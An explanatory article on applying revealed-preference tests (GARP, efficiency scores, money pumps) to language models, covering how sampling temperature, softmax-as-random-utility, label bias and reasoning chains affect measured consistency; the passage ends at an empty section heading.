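# Stochastic choice, sampling temperature and the measurement of consistency in language models

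## What choice consistency means and how a language model's answers become choice data

A series of choices is consistent if one fixed ranking of the options, or one utility function (which assigns each option a number, higher for better), could account for all of them. Economists have built tests for consistency since Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s and have run them on shoppers, students, children and monkeys. The tests don't measure whether preferences are sensible, so someone who spends all their money on a single food can still be consistent.

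Since 2023, researchers have given the same tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. This causes problems because economists designed their standard tests for a chooser who gives one answer per question.

### Revealed preference and GARP

Revealed preference means inferring an agent's preferences from what it buys. If an agent buys bundle x when it could have afforded bundle y, its purchase reveals that it likes x at least as much as y. If another purchase reveals that it likes y at least as much as z, we can infer that it likes x at least as much as z, even if it never had a choice between x and z.

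The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, then x was not strictly cheaper than y when the agent bought y. Otherwise, the agent passed up something at least as good as y that would have left it with money to spare.

The reason for using GARP is a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. As the economist Isaiah Andrews explains in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a well-behaved utility function that every purchase maximises within its budget. (Well-behaved means, roughly, that more is better and that the function has no jumps and no increasing returns.) So if a list passes, no other test of the same list could rule out that the agent was maximising some utility function. Passing doesn't identify which one, because many usually fit, and Andrews stresses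 that a coherent agent's objective could still be terrible.

### Two purchases that break the axiom

An agent with a budget of 100 goes shopping twice for the same two goods.

| Prices of goods 1 and 2 | Bundle the agent buys | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (20, 40) | 100 | 80 |
| (2, 1) | (40, 20) | 100 | 80 |

On each day the agent buys more of the more expensive good. On the first day it could have bought (40, 20) for 80 but chose (20, 40). On the second day it could have bought (20, 40) for 80 but chose (40, 20). Each bundle is therefore revealed strictly preferred to the other, so the choices violate GARP and no well-behaved utility function fits them.

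GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so one small slip in a long list of purchases counts as a failure. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), or efficiency score, also due to Afriat, measures how close the purchases come to passing. Calculating it involves multiplying every budget by a fraction e and counting a comparison only if the rejected bundle would still have fitted within the smaller budget. The efficiency score is the largest e, up to 1, that leaves no violation. At e = 0.9, the agent above has 90 to spend, so the rejected bundle at 80 still fits on both days and the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8, the rejected bundle uses up the whole reduced budget, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears, giving a score of 0.8. This means that some utility function ranks each of the agent's purchases above every bundle that was more than 20% cheaper, and no utility function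 does so for a smaller percentage.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, put a cash value on the same fault. Picture a trader who knows the agent's habits. At prices (1, 2) the trader sells the agent (20, 40) for 100 and buys (40, 20) on the market for 80. At prices (2, 1) the trader sells the agent that (40, 20) for 100 and buys (20, 40) back for 80. The trader now holds the same goods as at the start, plus 40 in cash. The money pump index is this profit as a share of what the agent spent:

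$$\text{MPI}=\frac{\sum_k p^k\cdot(x^k-x^{k+1})}{\sum_k p^k\cdot x^k}=\frac{(100-80)+(100-80)}{100+100}=0.2$$

Here p stands for prices and x for bundles, k numbers the purchases around the cycle, and the first purchase follows the last.

The index of 0.2 and the efficiency score of 0.8 add up to 1 only because the example is symmetric. Suppose the agent had bought (45, 10) on the second day, which also costs 100. That bundle would have cost only 65 on the first day, so the trader's profit rises to 35 + 20 = 55 and the index to 0.275. The efficiency score stays at 0.8 because it depends only on the link of the cycle that is easiest to break.

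Echenique and colleagues computed the index from two years of supermarket scanner records for 494 American households. Of these, 396 broke GARP at least once, but the typical violation was worth about 6% of food spending, or roughly 13 dollars a month, and the economists could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained it.

An agent can pass GARP and still lose money to a trader. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) point out in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* that avoiding every such pump is a stricter condition than GARP. For example, an agent might buy one unit of a good at a price of 1 and later, with more money to spend, buy two units at a price of 2 each. GARP holds, since the agent could not have afforded two units the first time. But a trader who supplies the agent on both days can buy two units at the low price and one at the high price, paying 4 in total,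 and sell all three to the agent for 5.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A money pump can be built without budgets. In the standard version, the agent has cyclic preferences over three options, which Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates with a job offer in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, B an associate professorship at 5,500 and C an assistant professorship at 6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank is worth a slightly smaller salary. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the larger gap in pay outweighs the difference in rank. The dean first gives the candidate A, then charges 20 dollars to swap it for C, 20 more to swap C for B, and another 20 to swap B for A. The candidate is back at the first contract and 60 dollars poorer, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

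Foresight protects the candidate from this sequence of offers, as Gustafsson agrees, but not from every sequence. A candidate who sees all three offers coming will stop at C, because accepting B leads to paying for A, which is worse than C. In a different sequence, the dean first offers to settle on A at once for a fee, then offers B if the candidate refuses, and C if the candidate refuses again. A candidate who turns down all three keeps A for nothing. Reasoning backwards, the candidate would take C over A at the last step, so the middle choice is between B and C, and the candidate would take B. The first choice is then between A with the fee and B, so the candidate pays for A.

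Many experiments on language models don't use budgets and instead have the model choose between two options at a time. A ranking can explain those choices only if they never form a circle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw number for every token in its vocabulary, the token score (or logit), and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

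$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The score of token i is z_i, and T is the sampling temperature, a setting outside the model's learned weights. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose a question allows only the answers "A" and "B", with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "A" about 73% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the effective gap between the scores and raises the figure to 88%. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 62%. By convention, a temperature of 0 means always choosing the top-scoring token. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the scores as utilities and the temperature as the size of the random noise added to them.

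A choice probability is the chance that an agent picks a given option from a given menu. For a one-token answer, the formula gives it directly. Many current models, however, write out their reasoning first, and *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) explains that such a model generates many tokens before the one that gives its answer. Each of those tokens can affect the answer. The choice probability is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, so it can't be calculated from a single set of scores.

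### What the experimenter writes down

The simplest record is one answer per question, usually at temperature 0. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran an early experiment of this kind on GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. Each task gave the model 100 points to divide between two goods at stated prices, and 25 such tasks made up one data set. The goods were risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to oneself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. With 100 data sets for each kind of good, between 81 and 95 of every 100 satisfied GARP, and the average efficiency score was at least 0.997. In a parallel experiment with human subjects, the Americans who got this same version of the tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. (How impressive such scores are depends on how often the same budgets would catch a chooser with no preferences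 at all.)

*Mind the Gap* (2026) also uses temperature 0, on the grounds that the resulting rankings are stable and so reflect the model's real propensities. Stability does not seem enough to show this, because at temperature 0 an option with a 51% choice probability leaves the same record as one with 99%, and the experimenter cannot tell a firm preference from a near tie.

Asking the same question many times recovers the difference. Foster began every decision in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and collected 480 replies per decision problem from models on local hardware, enough to estimate a choice probability near one half to within about 4.5 percentage points. Commercial models cost more to query, so Foster collected only 120 replies per problem from them, which widened the margin to about nine points. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in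 *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare every pair among 50 items repeatedly, under four wordings and in both orders, and computed the share of comparisons each item won. They also note that a user sees only one draw.

Estimates of choice probabilities are coarse when they rest on few draws. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) takes four answers per prompt and smooths the counts, so even four identical answers give a probability of only 0.9. Between 73% and 79% of prompts were unanimous, and the preferences in all of them look equally strong in the data. The probabilities are even harder to estimate when the menu is large. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a flight destination from Indianapolis produced only two different airports.

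Reading a model's token scores directly avoids the sampling error. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) labelled two moral violations "1" and "2", asked each model which was worse, and read its scores for the first token before any token was sampled. The two labels together had more than 98% of the probability on average in every model, so the ratio of their probabilities gave a choice probability from a single query.

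The method works only for short answers. Even for a three-letter airport code, the experimenter has to multiply the probabilities of successive tokens, and repeat this for each airport. The method also misses any effect reasoning would have had on the answer, so Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five of their models. They left out Claude because its developer, Anthropic, does not release token probabilities. Users report in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that OpenAI's interface returns an error when they request these probabilities from a reasoning model. *Online LLM Personalization* prefers sampled answers because the later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, can leave token probabilities poorly calibrated.

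Experimenters can no longer set even the temperature of some models. OpenRouter (2026), a service that relays requests to many companies' models, tells developers that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. With such a model, experimenters can only ask the same question repeatedly at whatever level of randomness the company has chosen.

### One choice per budget, or a distribution

GARP and the efficiency score take one bundle per budget as input. A sampled model has a distribution of bundles for each budget, so the score depends on which bundles are drawn.

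In the earlier example of two shopping days, a model might answer (20, 40) four times in ten at prices (1, 2) and (60, 20) the other six. At prices (2, 1), it might answer (40, 20) four times in ten and (20, 60) the other six. Each bundle costs 100 at the prices where it is chosen. An experimenter who asks once at each budget will find a GARP violation only when the two answers are (20, 40) and (40, 20), since (60, 20) and (20, 60) would each have cost 140 at the other day's prices. That happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of runs, which score 0.8, while the other 84% score a perfect 1. An experimenter who always got the likelier answer, as temperature 0 is meant to ensure, would record a 1 every time from the same model.

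A group of shoppers who each satisfy GARP could produce the same frequencies. For example, 40% could buy (20, 40) and then (20, 60), another 40% could buy (60, 20) and then (40, 20), and the remaining 20% could buy (60, 20) and then (20, 60). The violations in the model's record would then come from pairing one shopper's first purchase with another's second.

Economists have a theory for data of this kind. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) covers the case in which the observer sees choice probabilities on each budget instead of single choices, and interprets them as the behaviour of a population. These probabilities must satisfy Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter's axiom of revealed stochastic preference instead of GARP. McFadden and Richter showed that the axiom holds exactly when some random mix of consistent rankings could have produced the data, and *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye,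 2018) gives a one-paragraph proof of this result.

But the population reading may not carry over to a language model, which is a single system questioned many times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes applying the classical theory to language models as a translation problem, because the theory presumes one agent facing explicit budgets, whereas here the prompt has to stand in for the budget and the generated text for the bundle. The 16% of runs that fail are an artefact of asking one question at a time if the model is more like the crowd, but they are mistakes that a trader could profit from if it is more like a single shopper who sometimes picks the wrong item.

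## Temperature as the amount of noise in a random utility model

Economists use random utility models as a standard way to describe agents, such as shoppers, who sometimes choose a worse option. Each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, and the agent always takes the option with the highest total. It therefore chooses an option with a lower fixed part whenever the random parts more than make up the difference. Softmax, the formula that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities, describes this kind of agent. The token scores are the fixed part, and the sampling temperature sets the size of the random part.

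### From noisy utilities to softmax

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927 for people judging which of two stimuli is stronger, and he gave the noise a normal distribution. In 1959 Duncan Luce, also a psychologist, assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. He showed that each option must then have a fixed weight, with choice probabilities proportional to the weights. Daniel McFadden connected the two approaches in the early 1970s with his conditional logit model, a random utility model whose noise follows a Gumbel distribution and whose choice probabilities obey Luce's rule.

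*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) classifies random utility models by the distribution of their noise. Normal noise gives the probit model, and independent Gumbel noise gives McFadden's model. With only two options, McFadden's model becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers use to train language models on people's choices between two answers.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the vocabulary can mislead. Machine-learning researchers use "logits" for the raw token scores, while economists use "logit" for the probabilities that come out of softmax. In the economists' logit choice rule, the odds between two options depend exponentially on their utility difference divided by the noise scale.

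In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster prove that softmax and McFadden's model are the same thing. Give every token i the random utility

$$U_i = z_i + T\varepsilon_i$$

where z_i is its score, T is the temperature and ε_i is a separate Gumbel draw for each token. A Gumbel draw falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). It averages about 0.58, with a standard deviation of 1.28, and large positive values are more common than large negative ones. Suppose "A" scores 2 and "B" scores 1, and the draws are 0.2 for "A" and 1.5 for "B". At a temperature of 1 the totals are 2.2 and 2.5, so "B" wins. At 0.5 the same draws count for half as much, the totals are 2.1 and 1.75, and "A" wins.

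To find how often token i wins overall, start with a single rival j. Token i beats it when

$$\varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_i + \frac{z_i-z_j}{T}$$

Now hold ε_i fixed at some value x. The Gumbel formula gives the probability that j's draw falls below this limit, and because the draws are independent, the probability that every rival's draw does so is the product of these terms. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is

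$$\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_{j\neq i}e^{(z_j-z_i)/T}\Big)$$

The last step is to average over x, weighting each value by the Gumbel density, which is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)). The second factor of the density is just what the sum would contain if it included i itself, so it completes the sum. Write K for the completed sum and substitute t = e^(−x):

$$P(i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-x}\exp(-Ke^{-x})\,dx=\int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt=\frac{1}{K}=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

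This is the softmax formula. For scores of 2 and 1 at a temperature of 1, K for token "A" is 1 + e^(−1) = 1.37, so the probability of choosing "A" is 1/1.37, or 73%.

Many systems actually add noise to the scores when they choose a token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways for software to draw a token. One divides a line into segments whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities and picks a random point on the line. The other adds Gumbel noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest result. Modern implementations use the second method because it is faster on the parallel chips that run language models. Both methods produce the same probabilities, so nobody could tell from the answers which one the software used.

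Ordinary sampling draws fresh noise for every token. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) contrasts this with a method that draws one set of noise values and adds it to the scores at every step and on every prompt. With such persistent noise, a model gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. A high draw for the token "A" would also favour "A" on every menu, whatever it stood for. Fresh noise can't consistently favour one letter, so if a normally sampled model does so across many menus, the bias must come from its scores.

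The proof holds for any softmax, including one that picks the next word of a weather report, so it gives no reason to think that the scores measure how much a model values anything. Whether they do depends on whether they follow the content of the options, which experiments have to test.

### What temperature does to a score gap

With two possible answers, the better-scoring one wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/T)), where the gap is the difference between their scores.

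| Score gap | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 52% | 55% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a temperature of 1, repeated answers make it easy to tell a utility gap of 0.1 from a gap of 3. At a temperature of 0.01, the two gaps produce answers that look the same, and the answers show only the ordering of the options.

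### Why equal temperatures do not mean equal noise

Suppose the scores do reflect utilities, so that a label's score is κV plus a constant. Here V is the utility of the option behind the label, and the scale κ converts units of utility into units of score. The constant is the same for both labels and cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\exp\left(\frac{\kappa\,(V_A-V_B)}{T}\right)$$

Choice probabilities depend on scale and temperature only through the ratio κ/T. A model with a scale of 2 at a temperature of 2 therefore makes each choice with the same frequency as a model with a scale of 1 at a temperature of 1. An experimenter who sees only the choices can estimate the ratio, but not κ and T separately. To recover κ, the experimenter needs to know the temperature or have direct access to the scores before the software divides them by it.

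We can estimate some quantities without knowing κ or T. If utility rises with return and falls with risk, we can estimate from the choices how much return the model gives up to avoid a unit of risk, because κ/T multiplies both effects and cancels in their ratio.

Two models set to the same temperature can thus differ greatly in how noisy they are, and a single model may not respond to the setting as the formula predicts. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) fitted the logit choice rule to decisions by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about insurance claims and bets on urns. He varied the sampling temperature and estimated each model's sensitivity, meaning how closely its choices followed expected utility. If sampling the answer token were the only source of noise, doubling the temperature would halve the sensitivity. Helzner found a structured effect of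 temperature in two of the four pairings of model and task. In the other two, the data did not support such an effect, which could mean there was none or that the experiment was too small to detect it.

### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster measured the scale directly and checked whether a utility function was a fair description of the models' choices. In June 2026 they tested seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and five commercial ones. Several of the twelve models were already old, and all of them answered without reasoning first.

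Each prompt described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. Option A might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B 12% with 20%. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the next token was the answer. The pairs were drawn from 170 portfolios, with returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Buchanan and Foster read the open-weight models' scores directly. For most of the commercial models, they sampled 20 to 50 answers per pair at a temperature of 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens, because the formula doesn't hold if any are excluded.

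Six diagnostics, each running from 0 to 1, compared the answers with standard conditions on preferences:

- Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the labels on offer. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758, which means that a quarter of its probability went to other tokens. Ten of the twelve models scored at least 0.96.
- Monotonicity requires a portfolio with a higher return and less risk to be the likelier choice. Every model scored 1.000.
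- Continuity requires the preference to pass through indifference as one portfolio changes gradually from worse than a reference portfolio to better. Every model scored 1.000 here too.
- Transitivity looks at three portfolios. If the likelier choices put A above B and B above C, they should put A above C.
- Reflexivity requires equal probabilities for "A" and "B" when both describe the same portfolio.
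- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when a third portfolio, worse than both, joins the menu.

The models differed far more on reflexivity and IIA than on transitivity. Here they are in order of estimated scale.

| Model | Scale κ | Transitivity | IIA | Reflexivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.000 |
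| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.008 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.072 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.014 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.269 |
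| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.836 |

Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1.000. Buchanan and Foster's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but this leaves out Claude 4.5 Haiku. Random choices would score about 0.5, because the test counts only sets of three portfolios in which A is preferred to B and B to C, and random choices would then favor A over C half the time. Some of Haiku's failures may be due to chance, since 25 samples per comparison can easily put two nearly equal portfolios in the wrong order. The test uses only the more likely choice in each pair, so it amounts to a test of weak stochastic transitivity and doesn't measure how strong the preferences are.

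To estimate the scale, Buchanan and Foster assumed a utility of

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. All twelve models were risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. The scale varied much more, from 0.039 to 1.482, a 38-fold range.

For example, the sample menu offers 5% with a standard deviation of 10% against 12% with 20%. By the estimates for Gemma 4, the second portfolio is worth 5.1 units more, and multiplying by 1.482 gives a score gap of 7.6. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is worth 3.2 units more, but the score gap is only 0.12. Without any label bias, at a temperature of 1, Gemma 4 would choose the second portfolio 99.95% of the time and Llama would choose it 53% of the time. Both models rank the portfolios the same way, but an experimenter who asked each of them twice would probably conclude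 that Gemma 4 was consistent and Llama was guessing. Gemma 4 would need a temperature of about 38 to have as much noise per unit of utility as Llama has at 1.

A model's estimated scale, however, depends on the prompt and the menus. A more compact wording of the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's estimate from 0.039 to 0.020, and selecting menus at random raised Gemma 4's from 1.48 to 2.03. For the models with sampled answers, the estimate is also affected by errors in the assumed utility function, because a preference that the function leaves out looks like noise. This may partly explain Claude 4.6 Sonnet's modest scale, as the function fitted its choices worse than any other model's.

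### Label bias and mirrored menus

Most models failed the reflexivity test badly. When "A" and "B" described the same portfolio, nine of the twelve had a test result below 0.1, meaning that one label got more than 95% of their combined probability. Since the software draws fresh noise for every answer, this preference for a label must be in the scores the model assigns to the labels. Among the open-weight models, all but Gemma 4 favoured the first option.

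Buchanan and Foster remove the bias by asking every question twice, the second time with the portfolios swapped between the labels. Suppose that portfolio X deserves a score 0.8 higher than portfolio Y, but the label "A" adds 1.0 to whatever it stands for. With X as option A, the gap between "A" and "B" is 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. With X as option B, it is −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2. The model's likelier answer is "A" both times, so its top choice switches from X to Y when the order changes. Half the difference between the two gaps recovers the part that comes from the content:

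$$\Delta z=\tfrac12\left(\Delta u-\Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right)=\tfrac12(1.8-0.2)=0.8$$

Half the sum gives the label's advantage of 1.0. The calculation has to use scores or log odds. Averaging the choice probabilities instead gives X a share of 65%, whereas a content gap of 0.8 implies 69%. This error grows with the bias.

The bias behind the reflexivity failures also affects choices between different portfolios, as Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows. They consider the failures harmless because the two options are identical. For different portfolios, they counted how often the seven open-weight models picked the same label before and after the swap, so that position decided which portfolio won. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42%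 where the two portfolios had equal estimated utility.

The advantage isn't constant, although a constant one would produce the same pattern by tipping only close decisions. On menus of different portfolios, Gemma 4's advantage averaged 0.57 in favour of the second option. If it were always that large, the model's reflexivity would be about 0.72, but the measured reflexivity was zero to three decimal places. The average for Qwen 3 8B changed sign with the selection of menus, from +0.30 to about −1. Mirroring can still work, because it only requires the advantage to be the same in both versions of a single menu.

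Swapping portfolios between "A" and "B" can't separate a bias toward the letter from a bias toward the first position, because option A always comes first. In his study of newer models, Foster separated them by using three pairs of letters and independently varying which action got which letter and which was listed first, making twelve versions of each question. Both biases appeared when the models answered immediately. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in 78% of replies, and Nemotron 3.5 chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

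Letting the models reason before they answered did not remove the bias. When the prizes gave no reason to prefer either action, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed one in all 1,440 replies. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in at least 348 of 360. Each action was listed first in half of the twelve versions, so the pooled shares were near 50%. Someone who saw only those shares could mistake a model that almost always chooses the first-listed action for one that chooses at random.

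### Adding an option that should not matter

Softmax guarantees independence of irrelevant alternatives within a single prompt. The odds between two tokens depend only on their two scores, because the sum over all tokens cancels when one probability is divided by the other. If "A" scores 2 and "B" scores 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1. Including a third token with a score of −1 lowers them to 71% and 26%, but the odds stay at 2.7 to 1.

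We can't infer anything about a model's preferences from this, because the guarantee assumes that the scores of "A" and "B" stay the same. Adding a third portfolio lengthens the prompt, so the model recomputes every score. If the score of "B" rose from 1 to 1.6 and the score of "A" didn't change, the odds of "A" over "B" would fall from 2.7 to 1.5.

Buchanan and Foster convert the change in the logarithm of the odds, d, into an index:

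$$\text{IIA}=\frac{2}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

In the example, d is 0.6 and the index is 0.71. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15. These conversions are rough because each published score is an average over many menus.

Economists do not always regard independence as a requirement of rationality. In the textbook counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the logit choice rule gives each option a probability of one third, although the commuter has no new reason to drive less. The portfolio test avoids this problem because its third option is worse than both of the others and duplicates neither.

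The changes in the odds mostly reflected stronger or weaker preferences, and the ordering was more stable. If a model goes from choosing a portfolio 99% of the time to 87%, the odds of choosing it fall by a factor of about 15, but the model still prefers the same portfolio. At a temperature near 0, this change would not be noticeable in the model's choices unless the two portfolios were almost tied.

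### How cooling can lower a consistency score

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more predictable, so one might expect it to raise every measure of consistency. It has no effect on transitivity, monotonicity or continuity, because Buchanan and Foster compute these from which option is likelier, and dividing all the scores by the same positive number can't change that. Completeness improves if the top-scoring token is one of the labels on offer. But reflexivity gets worse. For two identical options whose labels differ in score by b, the index is

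$$\text{Reflexivity}=\frac{2}{1+e^{|b|/T}}$$

If b is 1, reflexivity is 0.76 at a temperature of 2, 0.54 at 1 and 0.24 at 0.5. The bias in the scores is the same at all three temperatures, but it shows more consistently in the choices as the temperature falls because there is less noise to hide it. The IIA index has the same form and also falls with the temperature, unless the odds don't change at all.

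A small scale improves these two indices in the same way as a high temperature, so using them to compare models can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B has the best reflexivity of the twelve models and by far the smallest scale. On menus of different portfolios, Llama gave the first option an average advantage of 0.17 in score. Divided by the model's scale of 0.039, this was worth about 4.5 percentage points of return. For Gemma 4, which has the worst reflexivity, the average advantage was worth only 0.4 percentage points. Consistent with this, when a higher return came with a higher risk, position decided 14% of Llama's comparisons and 4% of Gemma 4's. These figures are a better guide than the reflexivity scores for picking a model to choose investments.

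Buchanan and Foster note that models with low reflexivity also tend to have low IIA scores, and suggest that sensitivity to position causes both. Differences in scale could explain part of the pattern, since a larger scale lowers both indices. Neither explanation fits every model. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.797 on reflexivity but 0.327 on IIA, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the second-largest scale but an IIA score of 0.802.

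A training experiment in the same study comes closer to isolating the effect of scale. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same nearly risk-neutral preferences, with target scales of 1, 2 and 4. The IIA index was 0.948 at a target scale of 1, 0.857 at 2 and 0.496 at 4. If a larger scale had only magnified the distortion already present at a scale of 1, the index at 4 would have been about 0.80. The models with larger scales were therefore probably also more sensitive to the extra option in units of utility.

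Label bias almost disappeared in all three copies. The training penalised the models for favouring either label, and reflexivity was above 0.99 at every scale. Noise can't explain such a score at a scale of 4, about a hundred times the original model's scale.

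## Where sampled answers stop following that model

Softmax exactly matches the logit choice rule for a single token drawn from the full vocabulary at a known temperature. Most uses of language models break at least one of these conditions. A random utility model with a different noise distribution could often still describe the choices, but in some cases no random utility model can.

### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

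When a model writes a chain of reasoning, c, before its answer, a, its choice probability is an average over all possible chains:

$$P_T(a\mid x)=\sum_c P_T(c\mid x)\,P_T(a\mid x,c)$$

Here x is the prompt and T the temperature. The first factor is a product of softmax probabilities, one for each token in the chain. For a one-token answer, halving the temperature doubles the log odds. An average of softmax formulas does not follow this rule, because the temperature also changes which chains are likely.

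Suppose a model's reasoning starts with either "return" (score 1) or "risk" (score 0). After "return", answer A scores 0.5 higher than B. After "risk", B scores 3 higher than A.

| Temperature | Starts with "return" | A after "return" | A after "risk" | A overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 56% | 18% | 42% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 5% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 73% | 0.2% | 64% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99% | under 0.1% | 99% |

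The model usually chooses B at a temperature of 1 and A at 0.5, although its scores are the same at both temperatures. When the choice is a single token, lowering the temperature can't change which option is more likely. Transitivity tests depend on which option is more likely, so temperature can also change the results of these tests for reasoning models.

A mixed logit averages the logit formula over different tastes. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) decided against using one to model choices between hotel rooms, because they considered each language model a single agent with one set of tastes. That argument seems weaker for a reasoning model, which might weigh price heavily in one chain of thought and barely mention it in the next. But a mixed logit may not fit a reasoning model either, because it assumes the same mix of tastes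 on every menu. The model writes its chain of thought after reading the menu, so the mix could change with the options.

Reasoning seems to make choices more consistent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on four axioms of expected utility theory, and the models that reasoned first complied more often. For completeness, a model had to make the same choice when a question was presented in both orders. For transitivity, its preferences among three options could not form a cycle. For continuity, the researchers raised the chance of the better prize in a lottery from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and the model had to switch between the lottery and a sure amount only once. For independence, its preference between two lotteries had to stay the same when both were mixed with a third.

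The continuity and independence prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so a model could pass by calculating expected values correctly, whatever its own preferences. The completeness test also penalises position bias. Buchanan and Foster remove this bias before scoring most of their diagnostics in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. This may be partly why Tak and colleagues consider models that don't reason unfit for economic tasks, while Buchanan and Foster found such models close to perfectly transitive.

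A model's final answer doesn't always follow from its chain of thought. When asked to choose between 20 and 30 dollars, the small model Qwen3-4B generated a long chain of thought about whether an AI can prefer money. The chain concluded that the model should answer "Indifferent", but the model then chose the 30 dollars. After a chain like this, the scores of the answer token are hard to interpret as the utilities of the two amounts.

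### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Many services discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 0, with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. A has 95.3% of the probability, which exceeds the top-p threshold, so the software never draws B. Any gap above 2.94 produces the same answers, so an experimenter can't tell a fairly strong preference from an absolute one.

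Adding a third option, C, with a score of −1 lowers A's share to 93.6%, so the software has to keep B as well, and it discards C. This raises B's choice probability from zero to 4.7%, even though the agent never picks C. In a random utility model, a new option can lower the choice probabilities of existing options but can't raise them, as long as it leaves their utilities unchanged, so no noise distribution could reproduce this pattern.

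The order of the steps can also change which tokens are kept. Google Cloud describes applying top-k, then top-p, then temperature, so temperature has no effect on the selection. In software that divides by the temperature first, lowering the temperature removes more tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, a gap of 1.5 would be enough to eliminate B.

### Amounts written digit by digit

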